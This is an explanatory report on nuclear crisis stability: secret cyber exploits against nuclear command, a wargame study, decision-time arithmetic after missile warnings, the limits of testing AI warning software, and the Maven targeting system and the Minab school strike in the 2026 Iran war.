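Suppose that war would leave each side worse off by 0.1, and that each puts its chance of winning at 0.5. Each would accept any share of at least 0.4, so a deal is possible. Now suppose A secretly obtains an exploit and raises its estimate to 0.8. It now wants at least 0.7, while B, unaware of the exploit, still wants at least 0.4. The estimates add up to 1.3, more than the limit of 1.2, so no settlement satisfies both.

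If A could prove its advantage and keep it, B would lower its estimate to 0.2 and accept a share as small as 0.1. They could then settle. But to prove its advantage, A would have to reveal the exploit. B would then fix the flaw, A would lose its advantage, and both estimates would go back to 0.5.

One objection is that the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than 0.1. Neither side can put its chance of winning above 1, so the two estimates can't add up to more than 2. If the total losses from war are at least 1, the full value of what is in dispute, some settlement is therefore possible however wrong the two sides are. In all but a few disputes, a nuclear war would cause losses at least that large.

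Supporters of the argument can reply that the exploit's owner may expect war to cost it much less, because it thinks most of the rival's missiles won't launch. But this doesn't lower the cost the rival expects. In the example, a settlement would still exist even if A expected war to cost it nothing, as long as B expected a cost of at least 0.3.

The argument works better if B does not expect holding out to lead to war. In a nuclear crisis, each side may hold out in the hope that the other will back down. Suppose B gets half the territory by settling and all of it if A backs down, but loses ten times the territory's value if neither backs down and nuclear war follows. Holding out makes sense for B only if it is more than about 95% sure that A will back down. B might be that sure if it believes its missiles work. But A believes it has disabled them, so it has much less reason to back down.

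A might also be wrong. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" for a rival's nuclear command fanciful. He thinks an attacker could at best hope for a "pause button", because a nuclear state has backup systems and, given time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. Lindsay sees the most danger when a strong cyber power, such as the United States, faces a country with a small arsenal and weak defences, such as North Korea. A small arsenal is easier to disable, but the danger still depends heavily on how much leaders would trust an exploit they could not fully test.

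### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when they or a rival has such an exploit. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region, declared that it now ruled the region, and threatened to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The researchers randomly gave teams one of four starting positions:

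- an exploit against the neighbour's NC3;
- a vulnerability in their own NC3, which the neighbour could exploit;
- both;
- neither.

According to the instructions, the exploit had a high probability of success and would cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. The description of the vulnerability was almost identical, with the roles reversed.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
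|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% of all teams did, and every one of them had an exploit. If fear of losing their own weapons had driven teams to launch, those with only a vulnerability should have been the most likely to do so, but none of them did.

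The groups were small. If the teams were evenly divided, each group had about 29, and nuclear weapons were used by about six teams with only an exploit and three with both. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in alerts. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is harder to attribute to chance, because if exploits had no effect, the probability that all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons would have one is only about 1 in 500.

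Players seem to have trusted their exploits more than the instructions justified. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Players often said a cyberattack seemed less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert. But cyberattacks also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce plan, meaning an attempt to stop the neighbour from using its nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on a cyberattack alone, 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned other attacks without a cyberattack.

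A vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability led to greater nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team's written plan cited fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

However, some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or planning to automate launches. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under such an order, mistaking a fault or spying for an attack could start a nuclear war without any leader deciding to.

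The vulnerability also did little to deter cyberattacks. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that also had a vulnerability. By the second scenario, having a vulnerability no longer deterred teams. Some said they attacked the neighbour's NC3 because they assumed their own was compromised.

The game is better evidence about overconfidence than about mistaken intrusions. Players with a vulnerability learned from their intelligence service that the neighbour had an exploit and expected it to work. They did not have to decide whether strange software they had found was for spying or sabotage, and nobody cut them off from their weapons during the game. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that knowing about a weakness leads people to strike first, but they do not show how people would interpret an ambiguous intrusion.

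Real leaders might also behave differently. The players wrote plans in a session of about three hours, without a live opponent, and faced no consequences for their choices. About 71% were American, and only 16% said they had nuclear expertise. The two countries in the game were equally strong, unlike the United States and North Korea. Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, because if even that had no effect, weaker exploits would probably not matter either. It did have an effect, so the game does not show how leaders would use a less reliable exploit.

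### Why most cyber operations have not escalated

Researchers who study actual cyber operations are generally less worried than those who start from nuclear theory. Schneider reviewed evidence from large collections of cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames, and survey experiments. In this evidence, cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises and sometimes helped calm them. The Cato Institute similarly concluded that cyber operations had not led to escalation until then, but warned that more aggressive American policies under the first Trump administration could change this.

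One explanation is that cyber operations can substitute for force. A government can respond to a provocation by damaging a network without killing anyone, and the other side can ignore the damage or repair it quietly. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, suggest that people also react less emotionally to cyberattacks than to more visible uses of force.

Some scholars reject the optimistic reading of this record. Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states use cyber capabilities in public and suffer little blowback. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejected that argument. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* examines whether finding an intruder could lead a state to use force. It considers how Chinese and American leaders think about cyber conflict and how their organisations conduct it, and concludes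 that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed". This conclusion is consistent with a low probability of escalation.

The public record is hard to apply to nuclear systems because it contains no intrusion into a nuclear command network during a crisis. If researchers studied 100 similar incidents and none had escalated, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of such incidents would, but they could not extend that estimate to incidents of a different kind. Any secret cases that did not escalate would support the sceptics, but outsiders cannot count them.

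The reasons for past restraint also apply less well to nuclear systems. A company can restore its files after an attack, and its government has weeks to decide how to respond. A government that thinks it is losing contact with its missiles may fear that it has only minutes to decide, and that it could lose the missiles for good before it regains contact. Governments can more easily ignore a cyber-attack on a company because such operations are covert, but that secrecy also makes it harder to rule out an attack on nuclear command.

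Cyberattacks may still replace air strikes in some cases. In the wargame, 20 teams planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear forces without combining it with other attacks, and some of them might otherwise have chosen air strikes. But another 19 planned a cyberattack to help their other attacks succeed. The targeted country might be unable to tell the two plans apart until the aircraft arrived.

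## Decision time in a missile attack, and what AI does to it

A government that doubts a warning of missile attack can wait for another sensor, ask specialists to look at the raw data, or telephone the other side. Each of these takes minutes. Decision time is what remains for a leader to deliberate after subtracting the time that everyone else needs:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening) − (transmission + execution)

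Detection ends when a sensor first reports the launch. During assessment, crews judge whether the report shows a real attack. Convening means getting the leader and advisers onto the same call and briefing them. Once the leader decides, officials transmit the order and crews execute it by launching their missiles. The sum applies only if the leader wants those missiles to leave before the first incoming warhead lands.

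### Three attacks, minute by minute

According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Regional missiles, submarine missiles and hypersonic weapons (very fast weapons that can manoeuvre) may allow only a few minutes. In Knight-Boyle's account of the American system, a missile from Russia takes half an hour to arrive, the launch order takes about one minute to prepare, and land-based missiles take two minutes to leave their silos.

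The shorter flight times can be estimated from the distance travelled. A missile that climbs at 45 degrees and travels a fairly short distance R stays in the air for about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives about 9 minutes for a submarine missile fired from 1,500 km away, and about 6 minutes for a missile that travels 700 km, roughly the distance from Islamabad to Delhi. Allowing another minute for the engine burn brings the totals to about 10 and 7 minutes. A missile on a lower, flatter path could arrive sooner.

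The other entries in the table are assumptions.

| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile near the US coast | India–Pakistan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 10 | 7 | Knight-Boyle for the first, estimates for the others |
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 | Assumed |
| Convening | 5 | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
| Transmission | 1 | 1 | 1 | Knight-Boyle for the US, assumed for India and Pakistan |
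| Execution | 2 | 2 | 2 | Knight-Boyle for the US, assumed for India and Pakistan |
| **Decision time** | **18** | **−2** | **−5** | |
| Decision time with leaders already on the call | 23 | 3 | 0 | Assumes 2 minutes for assessment and 1 for convening |

A negative number means the order would come too late even if the leader decided instantly. The 18 minutes in the first column also depend heavily on the flight time. At the bottom of Hays's range, the same steps would leave three or four minutes to decide, depending on whether his 15 minutes start at launch or detection.

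The short flight time in the submarine column applies better to Washington or a bomber base near the sea than to American silos. The silos are far inland, so a missile fired at them from near the coast would fly for longer than ten minutes. In an attack with the shorter flight time, the deadline comes from the danger to the president and the bombers, since the silos would survive a little longer.

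The Indian and Pakistani figures are the least certain. One minute for detection is probably too short, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Two minutes for execution assumes that the warheads are already on the missiles and the crews are waiting.

### When a check still fits

A leader has time for a check if the decision time covers both the check and the thinking that follows it. Suppose the check takes five minutes and the leader wants another five to consider the result. The other steps in the table take 12 minutes, so the missile's flight must last at least 22. An intercontinental attack with a half-hour flight leaves eight minutes to spare. Neither of the attacks with shorter flights leaves enough time for the check, even if the leaders are already on the call.

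Checks take up less decision time when they run alongside other steps. American radars could pick up an intercontinental missile from Russia about ten minutes after launch. In the example, the leader's call is ready after nine minutes, so waiting for this second kind of sensor would use only one minute of decision time. Specialists can also examine the satellite data while officials are still trying to reach the president.

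The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 shows how much decision time depends on the type of missile. If the Russians needed nearly ten minutes to identify the rocket, a half-hour missile flight would have left them plenty of time. But they suspected a submarine missile. With a ten-minute flight, they would have had to order their own launch within about seven minutes of the missile's launch, before they had identified it.

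### Why posture sets the deadline

Physics determines when a warhead arrives, but whether a leader has to decide before then depends on the country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, the plans for using them and its command arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who worked on military AI, writes that leaders may have only minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario but days or weeks in others.

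The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compares countries on this point in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and in peacetime they typically store warheads apart from the launchers. India would usually not have the option described by the −5 in the table, because fitting the warheads would take longer than the missile's flight. It would have to absorb the strike and respond afterwards.

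Even for the United States, the 18-minute limit applies to only one of its options. A president willing to rely on submarines can let the deadline pass. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it would serve. If a country had no missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground, an erroneous sign of attack would put its leader under much less pressure.

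A government with secure submarines may still have a reason to decide early if it doubts that its leader, or its links to the submarines, would survive the first strike. How strong that reason is depends on who can take over and how quickly, and governments keep most of this secret.

A country's posture also affects how much time it has for safeguards. SIPRI notes that some countries leave the decision to one person, while others, possibly including China, may require a collective body to approve it. Reaching more people takes longer. A country that plans to ride out the attack can usually wait, but one that plans to launch before impact has very little time to spare.

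### How AI could add minutes

Warning software cannot slow down a missile. It can also do little to improve the detection of ballistic missiles, because satellites pick up the heat of their engines almost at once. It might help more with cruise missiles and drones, which are harder to spot from space.

AI could save the most time in assessment, where crews may have to work out why a satellite report, a radar track and an intelligence message disagree. Lin accepts that AI could speed this up. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for Chatham House's magazine, Messmer (2025) writes that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than people. Hays similarly argues that clearer warning data would leave time for a longer conference with more people in it, if engineers design the system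 well and crews use it properly.

This argument is strong because the missile's arrival time does not depend on how quickly the crews work. As long as the deadline stays fixed, the leader gains every minute the crews save. A few extra minutes could be enough to reach an adviser who disagrees, or someone in the other government.

AI might also prevent some false alarms from reaching a leader. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. The second method is attractive because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, though catching some of those faults would not have required advanced AI. In June 1980, the displays showed missiles while the sensors showed nothing,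 and a simple program that compared the two could have flagged the difference.

AI can save at most three minutes on assessment, because that is how long assessment takes. If assessment became instantaneous, decision time in the three examples would rise to 21, 1 and −2 minutes. The country with the most time would gain a useful margin, but India and Pakistan would still have none.

A larger gain could come from work done before any launch. In the table, having the leaders already on the call saves the four minutes needed to convene them, which is more than perfect assessment software could save. AI could make this possible if it analysed intelligence well enough to warn of an attack hours ahead, but that is much harder than recognising a missile. SIPRI notes that software can predict where a missile will land, because the missile follows physical laws, but may fail when it has to infer what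 people intend.

In good conditions, transmission and execution together take only three minutes, so AI could save little time there. If an enemy were jamming communications, the rerouting software that Hays describes might save much more, though mainly by preventing delays.

### How AI could take minutes away

The argument for time gained depends on the deadline staying where it is. There are three ways in which it might move.

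The first comes from rivals, who can use AI too. They might field weapons that arrive faster or that sensors detect later. In the submarine example, a rival that cut the flight time from ten minutes to eight would cancel out two minutes saved in assessment. SIPRI is more concerned about AI that helps a country find and strike an opponent's mobile missiles, submarines and command sites, even with conventional weapons. A country that feared losing its forces this way might want to use them earlier.

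SIPRI expects such fears to push governments towards riskier postures. If a government that now plans to ride out an attack switched to launch on warning, it would have a new deadline, perhaps with minutes to decide instead of days. Countries with small arsenals would probably face this pressure first. SIPRI thinks large and varied arsenals are likely to remain fairly secure in the near term, while countries such as India, Pakistan and North Korea could become more vulnerable. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are also among the shortest.

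Officials can also shorten decision time themselves, by expecting answers sooner. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes warning from interpretation. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to work out what it means, consult allies and consider how the other side will read their response. They may also act while they are still unsure what is happening, if doing nothing looks riskier than taking a limited precaution.

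An opponent may see that precaution, a deployment meant to keep options open, as preparation for an attack and respond to it, and the leaders then have to interpret the response as well. In RSIS's account, nobody behaves irrationally and the software makes no mistake, which makes the problem harder to solve with better engineering. RSIS is mostly describing military crises, such as those around Taiwan, in which leaders have hours or days. Its argument applies to the minutes after a missile warning only by analogy, although bombers starting their engines would also be a visible precaution.

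Finally, a government might use the time saved to launch sooner. Suppose AI cuts assessment of an intercontinental attack from three minutes to one, so that decision time rises from 18 minutes to 20. If planners then require the president to choose within ten minutes of the briefing, the president has eight minutes less than before AI was introduced. Hays worries about this kind of outcome, warning that faster systems could skip the sensors needed to confirm a first report and leave people too little time to deliberate. He wants resilience to come before speed. His table of risks puts automated threat assessment that shortens human decision time in the highest category and routine sensor monitoring in the lowest.

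Shanahan also lists benefits from AI in warning, but concludes that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, are likely to outweigh the benefits. Because this judgement is about shorter timelines, it does not rule out using faster analysis to give people more of the existing time to decide.

These three routes call for different responses. A government cannot stop a rival from building faster missiles by keeping AI out of its own warning centres. If the rival does build them, quicker assessment recovers some of the lost time, so the first route is as much a reason to use AI as to avoid it. The second and third routes are largely the government's own choice. It can refuse to shorten its procedures, though this may be difficult if it believes its rival has already done so.

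RSIS accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes dangerous. Messmer accepts that an AI system could report an attack that is not happening. They therefore agree on much of the technology and disagree mainly about how governments will use the time that faster warning gives them. There is no public evidence on this from any nuclear warning system.

### What armed forces are building

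In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays quotes the statement, in which Cotton also described opportunities to adopt AI in the architecture of nuclear systems while keeping it subordinate to people. Cotton was describing an intention for nuclear command, not a working warning system. It is unclear from the statement whether "accelerate" means giving leaders more time or asking them to decide faster.

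Experts interpret the public evidence differently. Shanahan quoted the same testimony, but wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Saltini and colleagues considered it highly likely that the United States had begun to do so. They may disagree partly about what counts as "directly". A program that removes noise from satellite data would be part of NC3 on a broad definition, but it would have no formal role in the decision. Lin notes that nobody outside these governments knows how any particular country uses AI for a given task in nuclear command.

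The project closest to nuclear warning is machine-learning software that rejects false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Because the Space Force runs the satellites that would detect a nuclear attack, such software could become part of nuclear warning. Agahi does not show that warning crews are using it.

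The most detailed public specification is for software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving, or preferably within two. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, requested the software and gave companies until 24 September 2026 to respond (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

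Peck presents this as a tool for missile defence and for threats in space, and does not call it a nuclear warning system. Agahi discusses it as an example of how AI could help with nuclear warning, which is a possible use but goes further than Peck's report. The five-second limit applies to the delay between receiving data and displaying it, not to how long a person may think. But the alerts are meant to support anything from review by an analyst to full automation, which could leave out the person altogether.

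Hays describes two more projects outside nuclear warning. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops interceptors, has experimented with AI that distinguishes missile trajectories from clutter. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. The Air Force has not formally made this system part of nuclear operations.

Projects outside nuclear warning may still affect it, because warning systems share equipment. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines Strategic Command's rules for missile warning. (Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group, is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) The same infrared satellites and control station supply both the strategic system, which warns national leaders of an attack on North America, and the theatre system,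 which warns forces in a region such as Europe or the Middle East. Software installed to help one system could change what the other receives.

### Why AI warning is hard to test

Warning software can be wrong even if no one has hacked it. Engineers normally measure a system's error rate by comparing its outputs with what actually happened. Lin points out that bad outputs are recognisable only if there is some ground truth to test them against, which does not exist for a large nuclear attack.

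This is less of a problem for recognising missiles, because countries test them regularly and wars now provide many more examples. Hayes cites a typical figure of 6 to 20 missiles during a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites, and notes that hundreds may be fired in a day during a war. Engineers can use these launches to check whether software distinguishes a missile from sunlight or a fire, but not whether it would recognise the start of a nuclear war, which depends on where the missiles are going, what they carry and why someone fired them.

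Messmer identifies the same gap in the training data. Few nuclear crises have occurred, and each depended on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. A model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread a signal.

Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, but they can also be mistaken for real ones. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because realistic training data contains everything the system would be designed to look for in a real one. Someone had to look outside that data to realise that the alarm was false.

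Whether Lin is right depends on where the AI would have got its data. In 1979 the simulation reached the processed displays, while the satellites and radars detected nothing. An AI that read only the processed data would probably have treated the simulation as real, but one with direct links to the sensors could have detected the contradiction. Lin's argument is strongest for a test that feeds in simulated data at the sensors, because then there would be no contradiction to detect.

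Testing for rare errors also takes a long time. By a standard statistical rule, a government would need to run its software for about 30 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one every ten years. Engineers could test it much faster by replaying old recordings, but the result would apply only to conditions like those in the recordings.

Those conditions would probably change in a serious crisis, when the warning mattered most. An enemy might jam some sensors and destroy others, and many conventional missiles might be in the air. Messmer calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A model that made no mistakes during years of peace could become unreliable on the first day of a war, and no one could predict this from its peacetime record.

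Software can attach a confidence score to each alert, as the Defense Innovation Unit has requested. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of alerts scored at 95% turn out to be correct, and nobody can check this for alerts of nuclear attack.

A model's score can also mislead if attacks were far more common in its training data than in reality. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it scores a warning as 95% likely to be an attack. Even if that score is accurate for the training data, it means only that such readings came from attacks 19 times as often as from harmless events. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10 million beforehand, the warning raises it to about 1 in 500,000. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the warning would raise it to about 2%. In either case, an officer who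 saw "95%" might reasonably think that an attack was nearly certain.

Engineers can correct the score if they know how likely an attack was beforehand, but for nuclear war they can only guess. There is no public evidence about how well any military warning system makes this correction. The numbers here illustrate a general property of such scores, not a known fault.

It may also be impossible to find out why a model gave a particular score. Messmer distinguishes rules-based software, which follows fixed steps and gives the same answer each time, from neural networks, which learn patterns from examples in ways that are hard to trace. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could give reasons for doubting his computer, and other officers could have argued with them. A crew with three minutes for assessment could not work out why a neural network gave its score, but they could look at the original sensor data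 if the software displayed it.

Human crews have never faced a real nuclear attack either, and they also train on simulations, so it is unfair to demand perfect testing of AI. But the crews have a long record of recognising false alarms, which new software lacks. Running the software alongside them for years, without passing its alerts beyond the crew, could build a comparable record. This would test how it handles false alarms in peacetime, but not whether it would recognise an attack.

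### Speed against false alarms

Strategic Command's rules show how warning officers have dealt with the choice between speed and certainty. The 111-page instruction that Hayes analyses dates from 2011, and the Nautilus Institute obtained a censored copy in 2018 under freedom of information law. A newer version may have replaced it.

The instruction requires strategic warning to be accurate and unambiguous as well as timely, because there is little room for error. For theatre warning, it puts speed first, a standard it calls "assured" warning. Missiles fired within a region arrive so soon that commanders prefer the fastest possible reports, even if more of them are false.

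Both standards make sense, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. It is worth acting on a warning when

p > F / (F + M)

where p is the chance that the warning is true, F is the cost of acting on a false one, and M is the cost of ignoring a true one. If soldiers take shelter for nothing, they lose some time, while ignoring a real missile could kill them. If ignoring it would be 100 times worse, they should take shelter whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. For a nuclear launch the costs may be the other way round. If launching by mistake would be 100 times worse than losing the land-based missiles, a leader should not launch unless the chance is above about 99%. These ratios are invented, and many people would put the second one much higher.

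Telling the president about a possible attack is a separate decision from launching, and a mistake in it does much less harm. A warning system can therefore report a possible attack at a fairly low level of certainty without anyone having to launch at that level. But this works only if the people who receive the report know how uncertain it is.

The same instruction acknowledges that officers can adjust the balance between detecting real events and producing erroneous reports, but can never eliminate the errors. An example shows how waiting affects that balance. Suppose a crew gets one new sensor reading a minute, and each reading has a 1% chance of showing a missile that is not there. If the readings are independent and the crew waits for several in a row to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls quickly:

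| Readings that must agree | Time needed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 1 in 1 million |

Cutting the wait from three minutes to one would make false alarms 10,000 times as common. AI can save time without causing this if it analyses all three readings faster once they have arrived. Raising the alarm after the first reading would save more time but give up the evidence from the other two. A five-second limit on processing does not give up any evidence, as long as nobody treats the first display as the final answer.

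Waiting for more readings may also fail to expose a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can last several minutes, so three readings from the same satellite may all be wrong for the same reason. A radar reading would be more useful than two more from the satellite, so a faster link to a second kind of sensor could improve a warning more than faster analysis of the satellite data.

Strategic Command's rules also allow theatre crews to drop a safeguard against accidental missile reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send out a report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow a single action. This saves a few seconds but removes the check when people are most likely to believe a mistaken report.

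Theatre forces can also receive the first spoken report before anyone has verified it, because it goes to them and to the centre that verifies it at the same time. If the report is false, the crew has to send a cancellation. This is sensible for soldiers, who can leave their shelters when the cancellation arrives, but it would be a poor arrangement for a decision that nobody could reverse.

Strategic warning keeps stricter checks, including dual phenomenology, but Hayes doubts that it can be as unambiguous as the rules demand. Real information is often incomplete or damaged, and he thinks a system designed around unambiguous data could mislead the people who rely on it. An AI model might make this worse if it combined conflicting reports into one clear picture that hid the conflict.

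Hayes also worries that mistakes could spread from one system to the other. During the Cold War, some experts were reassured by the loose links between regional commands, because an error in one place would probably not spread far. Hayes thinks today's more centralised system could spread and amplify an error within minutes. This is his impression from the rules, and he does not describe a case in which it happened.

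The number of launches in a modern war is some reason to take the concern seriously. If 1 in 200 theatre reports were false, a region with 200 launches a day would produce about one false report every day. Troops could tolerate that, but if software built for theatre warning sent the same reports to a strategic warning centre, the crews there would need time to find the false one while the war made a real attack more likely.

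## AI-assisted targeting and the pace of conventional war

Much of the AI that armed forces use helps them choose what to bomb and has no role in nuclear warning. It can still affect nuclear decisions. A country under fast conventional attack may lose command posts, missiles and leaders within hours, and a nuclear-armed government must decide what to do with its nuclear weapons during the attack. The largest public example of such an attack is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

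### How Maven speeds up targeting

An air strike is one part of a cycle that American officers call the "kill chain": find something, identify it, choose a weapon, approve the strike, carry it out, and assess the damage. The main American software for this is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, covers most of the steps:

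- To find targets, image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like one.
- To identify them, an analyst checks the label against radar, intercepted signals and documents, which Maven shows on a single map.
- To choose a weapon, the software ranks the available aircraft and units by distance, fuel and time to strike.
- To approve the strike, a person picks an option and sends the order from the same screen.
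- During the strike, users can watch the results on live video, but Maven cannot make a missile fly faster.
- To assess the damage, it can review the reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Software probably saves the most time in collecting information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean that a 100-hour job would take 12.7 hours if software made the collecting ten times as fast and left the analysis unchanged. The same staff could then handle almost eight times as many targets while spending just as long analysing each one. But analysis would then take up nearly a quarter of the time, so anyone who wanted to go faster still would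 probably try to shorten it next.

An American army corps used Maven in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence about its accuracy in war, because the organisers of an exercise usually know what each target is.

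### Three kinds of speed

Reports on the Iran war tend to run together the number of targets a force handles per day, the minutes of human review that each target gets, and the time political leaders have to reconsider. (Decision time after a missile warning is different again.)

A rise in the number of targets does not by itself show that review became shorter:

average review per target = (reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing) / targets

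Suppose 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, review 1,000 targets. If they finish in one day, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's attention. If they take two weeks, each target gets more than three hours, even though the number of strikes on the first day of the war is the same.

How much time leaders have to decide depends mostly on their own orders and on what the enemy does. A president can pause a campaign that hits 1,000 targets a day but may feel unable to pause one that hits ten.

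### Where the Iran figures come from

Most accounts give a figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, treats it as a claim. The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Klare, these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Both totals depend on how the attacker counts targets, for example whether a base with ten buildings is one target or ten.

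If the first day accounted for 1,000 of the 13,000, the other 37 days averaged about 325 a day, or about a third of the opening pace. The pace may have dropped because planners had prepared much of the opening list before the war, or because missiles or targets worth hitting ran short.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the comparison. The closest support in its article is a remark by an unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The official, from the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Even if those figures are right, they measure how fast people can prepare targets, and the number they can hit also depends on aircraft, missiles and crews.

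The evidence on human review is indirect. Much of the work of preparing target lists took hours in past conflicts but several minutes with Maven, according to Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decision. Neither account includes how long a lawyer or commander spent on a target, and RUSI considers the degree of human oversight unclear.

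### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45, an hour after the air strikes began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the fullest account of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site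 as a Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports an earlier finding by *The New York Times* that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show that the site had become a school.

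The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command, which ran the campaign, had only one of its ten civilian-harm specialists left. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

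The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the Minab strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, software can help with this kind of error, but Maven did not have this function before the strike.

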